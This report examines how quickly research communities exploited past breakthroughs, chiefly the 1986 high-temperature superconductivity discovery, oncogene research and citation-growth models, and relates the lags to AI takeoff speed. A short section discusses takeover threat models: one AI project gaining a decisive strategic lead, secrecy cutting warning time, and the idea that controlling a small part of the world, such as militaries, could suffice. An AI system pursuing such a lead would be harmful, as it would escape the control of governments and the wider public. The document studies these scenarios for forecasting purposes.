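# How quickly research communities exploit a breakthrough, and what that implies for AI takeoff

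## The question and the ideas it rests on

Much of what people credit to an important discovery comes later, from other research groups. Their researchers hear of the result, and some drop what they were doing to try to reproduce it and improve on it. This takes weeks in some fields and decades in others.

People who study the future of artificial intelligence care about that interval because of one scenario. Suppose a company or university laboratory found a much better way to build AI than current methods. Would its rivals, and the governments that might want to regulate it, have weeks, months or years before the discovery had its full effects? Nobody can observe the answer in advance, but researchers can use dated papers, citation counts and performance records to work out how fast others exploited earlier breakthroughs in physics, biology, mathematics and AI itself.

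### From a breakthrough to a bandwagon

A breakthrough is a discovery that makes a new line of work or a higher level of performance possible. In 1973, for example, molecular biologists joined the DNA of two species, one of which, like humans, has cells with nuclei. Nobody could study human cancer at the level of the gene until such methods existed.

Some breakthroughs attract many researchers. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura wrote that a scientific bandwagon exists when large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations "commit their resources to one approach to a problem". Her definition doesn't specify a timescale. Because this report is about speed, it uses "scientific bandwagon" to mean many researchers moving into one line of work within a short time.

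Fujimura studied the rush into oncogenes, cancer genes that, according to the theory she describes, arise from normal genes in the cell. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987, a twelvefold increase in projects and an almost nineteenfold increase in funding. The NIH only created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may reflect new labels on old work. Its spending on the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research grew about twelvefold over ten years, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

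The exploitation lag is the time from a breakthrough to a stated follow-on result, such as a hundred papers, a first replication or a doubled score. The result has to be stated because the same breakthrough has a different lag for each one. From 1973, biologists took about four years to develop workable methods for cloning genes and faster methods for sequencing them, and fourteen years to reach those 648 projects.

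It helps to divide the lag into four steps: noticing, moving in, replicating and improving.

*Noticing* ends when people outside the original group know of the result and see why it matters. Fujimura quotes a historian who judged that molecular biologists immediately understood what recombinant DNA made possible.

*Moving in* took longer. A laboratory that changes subject has to learn new skills, hire staff and buy instruments, usually on a budget that barely changes from year to year, and it has to give up work it has already paid for. Outsiders could not use the DNA techniques efficiently until specialists had standardised them. After that, the growing number of researchers using them attracted more, and by 1984, in Fujimura's account, researchers were joining the bandwagon mainly because others had.

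A result is *replicated* when an independent group reproduces it, and the replication lag is the time until that happens. A replication shows that the effect is real and, more importantly for the AI scenario, that more than one group has the know-how.

*Improving* means getting beyond the original result, and having more people work on a problem does not guarantee it. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, includes a quick check on renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. Grace saw surprisingly little relationship between the funding and the measures of technical progress, some of which ran "shockingly straight". This is a single example that she had not looked into further, but it is a reason to measure improvement separately from the number of people trying for it.

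A rival can also reach the same performance without replication, by using a different method. The catch-up lag is the time until a rival matches the leader's performance by any method.

Cases like the oncogene one apply to AI only by analogy. A cancer laboratory had to order reagents and wait for the next round of grants, whereas a new training method can spread as a few pages of text or code. But using such a method at full scale may require a very large number of chips.

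### The vocabulary of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Everyone would call a takeoff fast if AI systems went from matching an ordinary researcher to outclassing every expert in a few days, but writers draw the line between fast and slow in different places. In *Superintelligence*, the book Grace's group was reading, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts months or years. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by CeSIA's, so it is safer to give a length than a label.

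A local takeoff is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of all others. For example, one firm's systems might be able to do any intellectual work while its nearest competitor had only a good coding assistant. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a "hard" takeoff as a rise in capability that is fast, abrupt and local. A takeoff can have some of these properties without the others. It might take only months, for instance, but involve a dozen companies.

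A discontinuity is an abrupt jump in a performance measure, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If the best score on a test had risen by two points a year, and one new system raised it by twenty, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. CeSIA gives nuclear weapons as an example of a discontinuous jump in explosive power, and computer processors as a technology that improved more continuously. Progress is continuous in this sense if it is unsurprising, so it can be very rapid and still follow a curve that forecasters had drawn beforehand. A takeoff lasting decades could also include sudden jumps.

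Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If two fields each double their performance in ten years, one through two discoveries and the other through two hundred minor adjustments, the first is lumpier. However, a large idea doesn't necessarily produce a jump in performance, because performance can rise smoothly if the idea takes fifteen years to exploit. A single idea causes a discontinuity only if it is big and its exploitation lag is short.

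Warning time is the time between outsiders learning of a development and the arrival of the capability they would want to prepare for. If a government reads about a new training method in January, and a system built with it becomes able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided in September, the government has had eight months of warning. A developer that keeps the method secret can reduce the warning time to zero, even if its own work takes years.

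### Why a short lag cuts both ways

Bostrom summed up the speed of a takeoff in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. A breakthrough lowers recalcitrance. It also raises optimisation power, but only after people have noticed it and moved into the area. The shorter that delay, the sooner both changes act together and the steeper the growth, so a short delay favours a fast takeoff. Bostrom expected something like this when AI reached human level, as its new abilities attracted interest and investment.

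But the people who move in include the discoverer's competitors, and a short lag before they can reproduce the method makes a local takeoff less likely. Suppose the discoverer needs twelve months to turn a new method into its best possible system, and any rival needs just as long once it can reproduce the method. If rivals can reproduce it after two months, they finish in month 14, two months behind the discoverer. If they can reproduce it only after twenty-four months, they finish in month 36, and the discoverer has had two years alone with the finished system.

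Whether a leader stays ahead depends on how quickly it improves compared with how quickly its rivals catch up. Secrecy slows the rivals and has little effect on the leader's own speed. Publication, shared code and staff who change employers help rivals catch up faster.

How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability on some measure doubles every *D* months and the catch-up lag is *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. With a doubling time of twelve months, a two-month lead puts the leader about 12 per cent ahead. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of four. If the catch-up lag and the doubling time both fall to a tenth of their old values, that factor doesn't change. So a faster research community shortens the lead in months but may leave the leader's advantage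 in capability as large as before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, set out the usual case against a local AI takeoff in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). The case is that sudden jumps in technology are rare, a single project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and trade and theft spread what any one project learns. Kokotajlo then disputed it, though he later said that his argument contained a big mistake.

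The discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) had earlier covered some of the same ground. Grace considered the period before "crossover", the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Until then, she noted, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another participant objected that a project would not need half the world economy if it controlled the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.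 Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

The argument gets harder once AI systems do the research themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats that case mathematically and highlights a neglected quantity, the "generation time", which is the time it takes to complete one cycle of better AI helping to produce better AI. The closest historical parallel is how long human researchers have taken to exploit breakthroughs, which may be a poor guide if machines take over most of the steps.

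### Where the question came from

The dispute behind these definitions goes back at least to late 2008, when economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. That debate was mostly theoretical. After Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, several people tried to break the disagreement into parts they could check against the historical record.

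Grace's notes of October 2014 contain an early version of the question about exploitation lags. She proposed research to estimate "how much and how quickly" investment rises in technologies that look promising, and how much that affects the rate of progress. She credited some of her suggestions to a list of research projects by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three months later, a workshop produced AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. "Multipolar" here means that several AI projects stay roughly level. The participants wanted to know how far ahead the leading team in software tends to be and how often the lead changes, and they proposed collecting records of past lumpiness in AI.

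*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, compiled at about the same time by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, includes questions that matter to governments. It asks how much warning people would have before general AI and how large a project can grow while staying secret, and it lists the Manhattan Project and the Bletchley Park codebreakers among the cases to examine. It also suggests that several projects are more likely to take off together if takeoff is slow, if they share more of the necessary innovations, and if none of them needs special resources such as rare hardware. A short exploitation lag has opposing effects on this likelihood, because it speeds up takeoff but usually goes with more sharing. In 2018, AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* still listed a review of the arguments about whether takeoff would be local and fast. Well-informed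 people disagreed more than the known arguments could explain, and the group suspected that it was missing some.

Three broad expectations have come out of this, and each predicts something different about past breakthroughs.

Hanson holds that most of the value of innovation, in AI as in other fields, comes from many small advances. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to happen across the whole world, with no single system far ahead.

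Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will have built a slightly less capable one that already has large effects, so competitors and governments will have warning. This "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. CeSIA cites his comparison with an Industrial Revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster.

Yudkowsky thinks that one insight, or a handful, could take AI most of the way to superhuman ability. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, has a more specific version, in which the insight is a new paradigm (a broad approach to building AI, such as today's large language models) that needs little further research to go from unimpressive to superhuman. If so, whoever discovers the paradigm might finish improving it before most rivals notice it.

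Bostrom similarly wrote that AI could become very easy to improve if one last key insight arrived when everything else was already in place. Grace found this conceivable but doubted that it happens often on a large scale. She also didn't see what it had to do with intelligence in particular, since the same argument would apply to any other project.

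## A complete case: high-temperature superconductivity after 1986

The oncogene bandwagon built up over more than a decade. In high-temperature superconductivity, physicists took six months to go from a little-noticed paper to a record critical temperature more than two and a half times the one it reported. Performance in this field is also judged by that single number, so the lags are easier to measure than in most subjects.

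A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance when it is colder than its critical temperature. Scientists have known of the effect since 1911 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 1987). They give critical temperatures in kelvin (K), which are the same size as Celsius degrees but start at absolute zero, about −273 °C. A higher critical temperature makes cooling cheaper. Below about 20 K, a laboratory usually needs liquid helium, which is expensive, but liquid nitrogen is cheap and boils at 77 K. A material that superconducted above 77 K would therefore be much easier to study and use.

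### The record before 1986

Progress was slow for 75 years. According to the history in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026), the first known superconductor, mercury, had a critical temperature of 4.2 K, and by 1974 physicists had raised the record only to 23.2 K, in thin films of a niobium compound. That record still stood twelve years later.

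Many physicists thought the critical temperatures of superconductors were near their limit. The accepted theory, from 1957, appeared to rule out superconductivity much above 30 K. *The Crucial Things in Science Often Happen Quite Unexpectedly* (Kremer, Bussmann-Holder and colleagues, 2020) describes a seminar in the early 1980s at which someone asked Bernd Matthias, a veteran searcher for new superconductors, how high the critical temperature could go. Matthias smiled and guessed that it would level off between 30 and 35 K.

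### From one paper to a bandwagon

In 1985 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began studying oxides of barium, lanthanum and copper, which the chemist Bernard Raveau had recently discovered. They varied the proportions of barium and lanthanum step by step. In January 1986, according to Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, they saw signs of superconductivity at temperatures up to 35 K. They reported the result that spring, and the German journal *Zeitschrift für Physik B* published it in September.

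Their title began with "Possible" because, according to a history from Université Paris-Saclay, they had not yet been able to measure the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor expels a magnetic field. Without that measurement, a fall in resistance might have had some other cause.

Hardly anybody reacted to the paper at first. Gwynne (1987), in *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel*, reported that other authors had cited it once by the end of 1986. A replication changed minds. In early December, experimenters from the University of Tokyo announced at a conference in Boston that they had confirmed the Zurich result. John Rowell, guest editor of Physics Today's *High-Temperature Superconductivity* issue of June 1991, wrote that this was the moment many in the field remembered. Replication came about three months after publication, before most of the community had noticed the discovery, so the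 four steps don't always happen in order.

On 2 March 1987, three months after the Boston announcement, *Physical Review Letters* published a paper by M. K. Wu and colleagues, who had replaced lanthanum with yttrium and raised the transition temperature to 93 K, well above the boiling point of nitrogen. Newspapers had carried the news two weeks earlier. By April, several groups around the world had reported superconductivity above 90 K. One of these groups was Chinese. Zhu and Willett (2011), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Chinese Superconductivity Research, 1986-2007*, count the 1987 work of Zhao and colleagues on yttrium compounds among the pioneering results.

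On 18 March the American Physical Society held an evening session on the new materials at the New York Hilton. More than a thousand physicists waited in the lobbies for over an hour before the doors opened, and the meeting became known as the "Woodstock of physics".

Researchers in industry responded just as quickly. According to Friedman's *DuPont Superconductivity Team Achieves, Thanks To 'Networking'*, bench scientists at the chemical company DuPont took up the subject in early 1987 out of enthusiasm, without waiting for senior managers to see a profit in it, and made at least three major breakthroughs within months.

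Bednorz and Müller had their discovery to themselves for about eight months before the journal published it, and they lost the record six months later. Being first did not give them a lasting lead, even though they worked for a large company with one of the best physics laboratories in the world.

Two more families of compounds followed in early 1988, one containing bismuth and the other thallium. The new record was 125 K (*The Tc to Beat is 125 K*, Physics Today, 1988). In 1993 a compound containing mercury reached 133 K.

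| Date | Event | Critical temperature | Months after the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | Bednorz and Müller see the effect | up to 35 K | −8 |
| September 1986 | Their paper appears | 35 K | 0 |
| December 1986 | Tokyo group announces a confirmation | no new record | 3 |
| March 1987 | Yttrium compound | 93 K | 6 |
| January to April 1988 | Bismuth compound | 105 K | 16 to 19 |
| By April 1988 | Thallium compound | 125 K | 19 |
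| May 1993 | Mercury compound | 133 K | 80 |
| March 2026 | Mercury compound after pressure treatment | 151 K | 474 |

By April 1988, researchers had raised the record from 23 K to 125 K, 93 per cent of the total rise to the 1993 record of 133 K. The remaining 8 K took another five years.

A fast-moving community also produces wrong results quickly. Physics Today reported in April 1988 that many laboratories had seen hints of superconductivity above 200 K after the yttrium result. Some disappeared when people repeated the measurements, others had mundane causes, and none led to a new superconductor. Similar hopes rose and fell in 2023 over a material called LK-99.

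### The size of the jumps

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, one of the group's case studies of sudden technological progress, compares these temperatures with the earlier trend. Up to 1986 the record had risen by about 0.41 K a year. The 35 K material was 26 years ahead of that trend. The yttrium compound then raised the record by another 58 K, to 93 K, an advance that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

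Two smaller jumps also passed the group's ten-year threshold. One was a 14-year jump to 16 K in 1941, and the other was the ten-year jump to 105 K with the bismuth compound. (AI Impacts dates that compound to 1987, but *Physics Today* and *The first five years of high-Tc superconductivity*, a review from IBM, place the new families in 1988.)

Other researchers followed up the initial discovery with a jump five times as large. A forecaster who read Bednorz and Müller's paper on the day it came out would have had six months' warning of that larger jump. But almost nobody was paying attention for the first three months, so in practice the warning was closer to three months.

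AI Impacts also finds that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 K a year before the yttrium compound to 5.7 K a year afterwards. The second figure can mislead because the group's data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by 98 K between 1986 and 1993 and did not rise again until 2026. The average rise from 1993 to 2026 is about 0.5 K a year, close to the rate before the breakthrough. By this measure, the discovery led to a large, rapid improvement in performance but little lasting change in the rate of progress.

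### How the literature grew and shrank

Citations of the 1986 paper give a rough doubling time for research on high-temperature superconductivity. Gwynne reports one citation by the end of 1986, five in January and February 1987 together, and 29 in March alone. *On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami* (Pendlebury, 1988) puts the total at nearly 1,000 by the end of March 1988.

The running total therefore went from 6 to 35 during March 1987, which corresponds to a doubling time of about twelve days. Over the next twelve months it went from 35 to about 1,000, doubling every two and a half months on average. The doubling time of a running total is

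*T* = *t* / log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁),

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the totals at the start and end of a period of length *t*. For the longer period, that is 12 / log₂(1,000/35), or about 2.5 months.

These citation counts are only a proxy for the growth in papers. Pendlebury counted several hundred publications on superconductivity in the early months of 1987, far more than the citations at that point, which means many of them did not yet cite the paper that had started the rush. Journals also take time to publish finished research.

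The explosive phase was short. Citations in March 1987 were more than ten times the monthly average for January and February. They then peaked at about 1,250 a year, two years after the paper came out, according to Kremer and colleagues. That is about 104 a month, less than four times the figure for March 1987. The same study shows that the rush also raised the output of Müller, one of the discoverers, who had published between three and eight papers a year before the discovery and put his name to as many as 30 in 1987.

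The number of papers kept rising for longer. Barth and Marx's *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors* used chemical databases to count papers and patents on specific families of copper oxides, and found that output peaked about four years after each family's discovery. Durrani's *Slow death for a hot topic* (2006) gives the yearly figures from Barth and Marx's wider search of INSPEC, a physics database. Hillebrand's *Analysis of Condensed Matter Physics Records in Databases* (1999) covers all of condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and attributes its growth after the mid-1980s to the new superconductors. The counts differ because the searches were different, but they all peak within two years of one another.

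| What the study counted | Peak | Afterwards | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superconductivity papers in INSPEC | about 8,500 in 1990 | about 4,400 a year by 2006 | Durrani |
| Papers and patents on copper oxides with rare earths | around 1989 | 70 to 80 per cent lower by 2006 | Barth and Marx |
| Papers with the keyword "high-Tc" in Web of Science | about 3,100 in 1991 | about 1,400 a year by 2020 | Kremer and colleagues |
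| All condensed matter physics records in a nuclear science database | 1989 | steady fall until 1993 | Hillebrand |

Barth and Marx extrapolated the decline in a straight line and concluded that, unless someone made a major discovery, papers would stop between 2010 and 2015. Instead, Kremer and colleagues found that the high-temperature literature was levelling off at about 1,400 papers a year, and that citations of the 1986 paper had been growing again since about 2005. They attribute the renewed growth in citations to new classes of superconductor, including iron-based compounds. Although the field shrank by more than half, it remained much larger than it had been before the discovery. Barth and Marx found only 25 articles on the rare-earth copper oxides from before the discovery, against roughly 65,000 by 2006.

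Research on superconductivity was spread across several countries. Of the articles published between 1986 and 2007, Zhu and Willett counted 28,340 from the United States and 24,319 from Japan, followed by Germany with 11,363.

### Why the gains came quickly and then stopped

Research moved quickly largely because a laboratory needed so little to join in. To make the yttrium compound, a chemist could grind together ordinary powders, press them into a pellet and bake it for a day or so in a standard furnace. The basic test was to cool the pellet and see whether its resistance vanished. After March 1987, laboratories could do this with liquid nitrogen, and a small magnet floating above the sample made a convincing demonstration.

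Many researchers already had the skills and equipment. Hillebrand notes that condensed matter physics has many university groups that can run small and medium-sized experiments on similar apparatus, whereas some other branches of physics depend on large, one-off machines. A solid-state chemist in early 1987 could change subject without changing laboratory, which few of the cancer researchers in Fujimura's study could have done.

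The new superconductors have layers of copper and oxygen with other metals between them, so the obvious next step was to swap those metals while keeping the general structure. Hundreds of groups could try different substitutions at once, and only one of them had to succeed. This kind of search speeds up a lot when more people join.

It is harder to say why the gains stopped. Durrani reports that Barth and Marx thought researchers left the field because it lacked new discoveries and theoretical progress, and because other fields, such as nanoscience, were more promising. But they left too late to explain the stall. The record reached 125 K in spring 1988, and Rowell wrote in June 1991 that nobody had reported an accepted improvement for over three years. For most of that time, the number of papers was still rising or near its peak. Grace noticed the same pattern in renewable energy.

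More likely, researchers used up the easy substitutions and had no theory to guide their search. Twenty years after the discovery, Barth and Marx wrote that there was still no satisfactory explanation for why these materials superconduct at such high temperatures. By then, chemists had registered about 30,000 compositions in the rare-earth family, but none superconducted at higher temperatures than the bismuth, thallium and mercury compounds, which contain no rare earths.

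Most of the research did not aim to raise the record critical temperature. Of the roughly 65,000 articles and patents, more than 30,000 were about the yttrium compound and another 12,000 were about its close relatives. Interest in the bismuth, thallium and mercury compounds declined just as it did for the others, which Barth and Marx found astonishing because those materials had the highest critical temperatures. Researchers who join a bandwagon may prefer studying a well-understood material to searching for a better one.

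Small AI experiments are also cheap to try, but few organisations can afford the largest training runs. The superconductivity lags are therefore a better guide to how quickly AI ideas spread when they are cheap to test than to how quickly a rival could match a system that cost billions of dollars.

### Whether the 1993 record still stands

At ordinary pressure, the 1993 record of 133 K lasted until March 2026. (Zhu and Willett cite 138 K for a related compound containing both mercury and thallium, but most accounts give 133 K.) Until then, physicists had gone well above that temperature only by compressing their samples, which can't be done for a power cable. The same mercury compound reached 164 K in 1994 at 31 gigapascals, about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, and in 2019 a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen reached as much as 260 K at six times that pressure.

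Deng and colleagues, at the University of Houston, kept some of the gain in critical temperature after releasing the pressure. They squeezed small crystals of the 1993 compound between diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and then released the pressure suddenly. The crystals kept critical temperatures of 147 to 151 K. One sample showed what looked like a transition at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce it. Ching-Wu Chu, one of the paper's two lead authors, had also been part of the 1987 work on the yttrium compound.

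Cold Facts' *Scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026) still called 151 K the record in June 2026. But the altered state doesn't last. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that it survives for at least about three days at 77 K, with some loss of critical temperature, and that warming one crystal to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. Science News (2026) considered the finding credible but noted that the team had not confirmed that the resistance fell to zero. The best critical temperature for a material that could be stored on a shelf has therefore hardly changed since 1993.

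### The slow arrival of practical uses

The exploitation lag looks much longer when the follow-on result is a product. In 1987 politicians and investors expected levitated trains and faster computers. By 1988 Bednorz was advising people "to keep the optimism on a low level" (Cartwright 2018, *Temperatures rising*). Cartwright describes the three decades that followed as slow but steady progress.

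Older superconductors had taken even longer. Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, but practical materials arrived only in the 1960s, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1990) attributed part of the delay to the cost and complexity of cooling with liquid helium. The materials of 1987 did not need liquid helium, but they had other problems. A useful wire has to carry a large current, and in the summer of 1987 groups at IBM and Stanford University showed that nothing inherent in the new compounds prevented this, as Physics Today reported that December. But a long wire contains many small crystals, and current crosses the boundaries between them poorly. In 1991 Rowell still listed those boundaries among the unsolved problems.

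Few companies wanted to pay for the work. Rowell complained that no large US firm had made a serious commitment to magnets, motors or power transmission, and that the best progress on wires had come from two industrial laboratories in Germany and Japan. He thought US industry was losing interest just as researchers had learned enough to justify more interest.

Electronics went better, and Rowell credited much of this to a deadline. In January 1989 the US Naval Research Laboratory asked more than twenty companies and government laboratories to build microwave components from the new materials for a satellite experiment planned for 1992. Each had until July 1990 to deliver five devices able to survive in space. The components would do nothing useful in orbit and the funding was very modest, but Rowell called the progress remarkable and suggested using the approach more widely.

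## How soon a discovery is noticed and how its literature grows

Most physicists overlooked the 1986 paper on high-temperature superconductivity for about three months, until a replication drew their attention to it. We can judge whether that was fast or slow by comparing it with other papers. Citation databases show when researchers first cited a paper and how often they cited it in each later year. These records give a rough measure of how soon and how much researchers noticed millions of papers, most of which were not breakthroughs.

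### The usual history of a single paper

A paper's yearly citations normally rise for a few years and then fall. *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) studied the most-cited tenth of papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. In most fields, yearly citations to a paper peaked two to seven years after publication.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, derived a formula for this pattern from three assumptions. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, because they come across it more often (network scientists call this preferential attachment). A paper's novelty fades with age. Papers also differ in "fitness", which stands for how strongly the research community responds to them. The chance of a new citation is proportional to the paper's fitness, multiplied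 by its citations so far and by a factor for its age. The total number of citations at time *t* after publication is then

*c*(*t*) = *m*[exp(*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)) − 1],

where:

- *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set to 30 throughout because their results did not depend on it;
- *λ* is the paper's fitness relative to other papers;
- *μ*, the "immediacy", sets when the citations arrive, and a larger *μ* means a later peak, despite the name;
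- *σ*, the "longevity", sets how far the citations are spread out over time;
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The exponential comes from preferential attachment, which makes citations grow like compound interest. The growth eventually stops because Φ cannot exceed 1.

Suppose *m* = 30 and *λ* = 2. After a very long time, Φ is close to 1, and the paper ends with 30(e² − 1), or about 192, citations. At *t* = exp(*μ*), which Wang and colleagues call the impact time, the expression inside Φ is zero and Φ is one half, so the paper has 30(e − 1), or about 52, citations. Between 1996 and 2005, the impact time stayed at about three years for papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* but rose from 2.4 years to 4 for papers in *Cell*, a biology journal.

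In this model, the final total depends only on *λ*, while *μ* and *σ* affect only the timing, so people may be slow to notice an important discovery. The table compares two papers that have different impact times but the same *m* = 30, *λ* = 2 and *σ* = 1.

| Years after publication | Citations if the impact time is 3 years | Citations if the impact time is 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | fewer than 1 |
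| 3 | 52 | 5 |
| 10 | 146 | 41 |
| 30 | 187 | 125 |
| Eventually | 192 | 192 |

Three years after publication, one paper has ten times as many citations as the other, although both will end with the same number.

### How well early citations predict later ones

If the formula worked well on young papers, it could help identify important discoveries early. Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,492 papers from the 1960s in the *Physical Review* journals, all with at least ten citations in their first five years. They fitted the formula to each paper's early citations and predicted its total 30 years after publication. (They give the fitting period as five years in the main text and ten in a figure caption.) For 93.5 per cent of the papers, the true total fell within the predicted range. The range extends two standard deviations either way, so a total can fall inside it even if the prediction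 isn't close. Still, three older growth curves did far worse, and each underestimated the totals for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got worse results. They found that 14.75 per cent of papers received absurdly high estimates, with *μ* above 5 and *λ* above 10. With time in years, those values imply an impact time of more than 148 years and a final total of more than 660,000 citations. They reported that, overall, the formula predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count did.

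The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the random ups and downs of a short record. They wrote that standard statistical methods prevent this, and that their model outperformed the simple count with or without those methods.

A later test with a longer record partly supports both groups. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s for fifty years and sorted them into four classes by the shape of their citation curves. About 36 per cent of the papers collected more than half of their citations within two years, and the best prediction for these was that nobody would cite them again after year ten. The formula of Wang, Song and Barabási gave the best predictions for the other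 classes, but its error still averaged about 40 per cent for the 8 per cent of papers whose citations rose latest.

The late risers include many of the papers a forecaster would most want to identify. A late riser had about a 60 per cent chance of ranking in the most-cited tenth of the sample after fifty years. But Reia and Fontanari found no significant difference between late risers and other papers in citations two years after publication. A high early count can therefore show that people have noticed a discovery, but a low one is weak evidence that the discovery is unimportant.

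### Fast and slow recognition of discoveries

The same variety appears among famous discoveries. Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* examined 110 years of citations between papers in the Physical Review journals, up to June 2003. The average time between a paper's publication and the papers that cite it was 6.2 years for all papers and 18.9 years for those with more than 1,000 citations.

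| Paper | Year | Citations by June 2003 | Average age of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity at 93 K (Wu and others) | 1987 | 625 | 1.9 years |
| An alloy with a previously unknown kind of order (Shechtman and others) | 1984 | 559 | 7.9 years |
| A theory unifying two of the basic forces (Weinberg) | 1967 | 1,306 | 15.5 years |
| The accepted theory of conventional superconductors (Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer) | 1957 | 1,364 | 20.2 years |
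| A method for calculating how electrons behave in materials (Kohn and Sham) | 1965 | 3,227 | 26.6 years |
| Magnetism in certain manganese compounds (Zener) | 1951 | 643 | 46 years |
| An argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete (Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen) | 1935 | 492 | 59.6 years |

The figures for the 1980s are low partly because a recent paper can't have old citations. But the 1987 paper was 16 years old by 2003, so an average citation age of 1.9 years means that most of its citations came almost immediately. Two papers that announced a new particle, the J/ψ, in 1974 also had an average citation age of less than three years. Redner compares their citation histories to supernovae.

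Other discoveries stayed in use. A 1979 paper on how electrons become trapped in disordered materials received 40 to 60 citations in nearly every year after it appeared. Citations to Kohn and Sham's paper were still rising after almost four decades. Their paper described a method that researchers could apply to one material after another, whereas the J/ψ papers reported a single fact, which textbooks could soon include.

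Some papers attract little interest until decades after publication. Anthony van Raan, who studies scientific publishing, named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. One is Zener's paper, which received 17, 7, 9 and 4 citations in its first four decades and more than 600 afterwards. Physicists returned to it in the 1990s, when new ways of making thin films led to a surge of research on materials whose electrical resistance changes enormously in a magnetic field. Interest in four other papers from 1955 to 1960 revived at the same time. The paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen received 82 citations before 1990 and 515 from 1990 through 2003, thanks to new interest in quantum information.

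How common delayed recognition is depends on how it is defined. Among 353,268 papers, Redner found only eight with more than 300 citations and an average citation age over three quarters of the paper's own age. That number is low partly because few papers ever reach 300 citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues instead measured the delay and the strength of the revival on a continuous scale, for 22 million papers. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional and found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the sleeping beauties they identified became important in a discipline other than their own.

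*Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of citation networks, attributes the difference between sleeping beauties and quickly recognised papers to the immediacy, *μ*. This makes sense for a paper that gains readers slowly, but not for one that outside events revive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot account for such revivals. Their examples are older superconductivity papers, which gained citations after the 1986 discovery, and a mathematical paper on random networks, which became popular four decades late.

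A long exploitation lag can therefore end in very fast growth. Zener's idea took about forty years to attract many researchers, but most of them took it up within roughly a decade. If an important idea for AI is already in print and lacks only better hardware or some other component, its publication date is a poor guide to how much time people will have once that component arrives.

### Attention in larger fields

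Scientists also have more papers to notice than they used to. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) found that the number of publications in the Web of Science database grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1980 to 2012, doubling about every 24 years.

As output grew, researchers both found and forgot individual papers sooner. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found that the time to peak citations fell steadily in all four disciplines and that the decline afterwards became steeper. When they measured time by the number of papers published in the discipline instead of by years, the rate of forgetting was roughly constant, although the time to forget rose slightly in medicine and biology. A paper therefore loses attention after about the same number of newer papers have appeared, whether that takes twenty years or ten.

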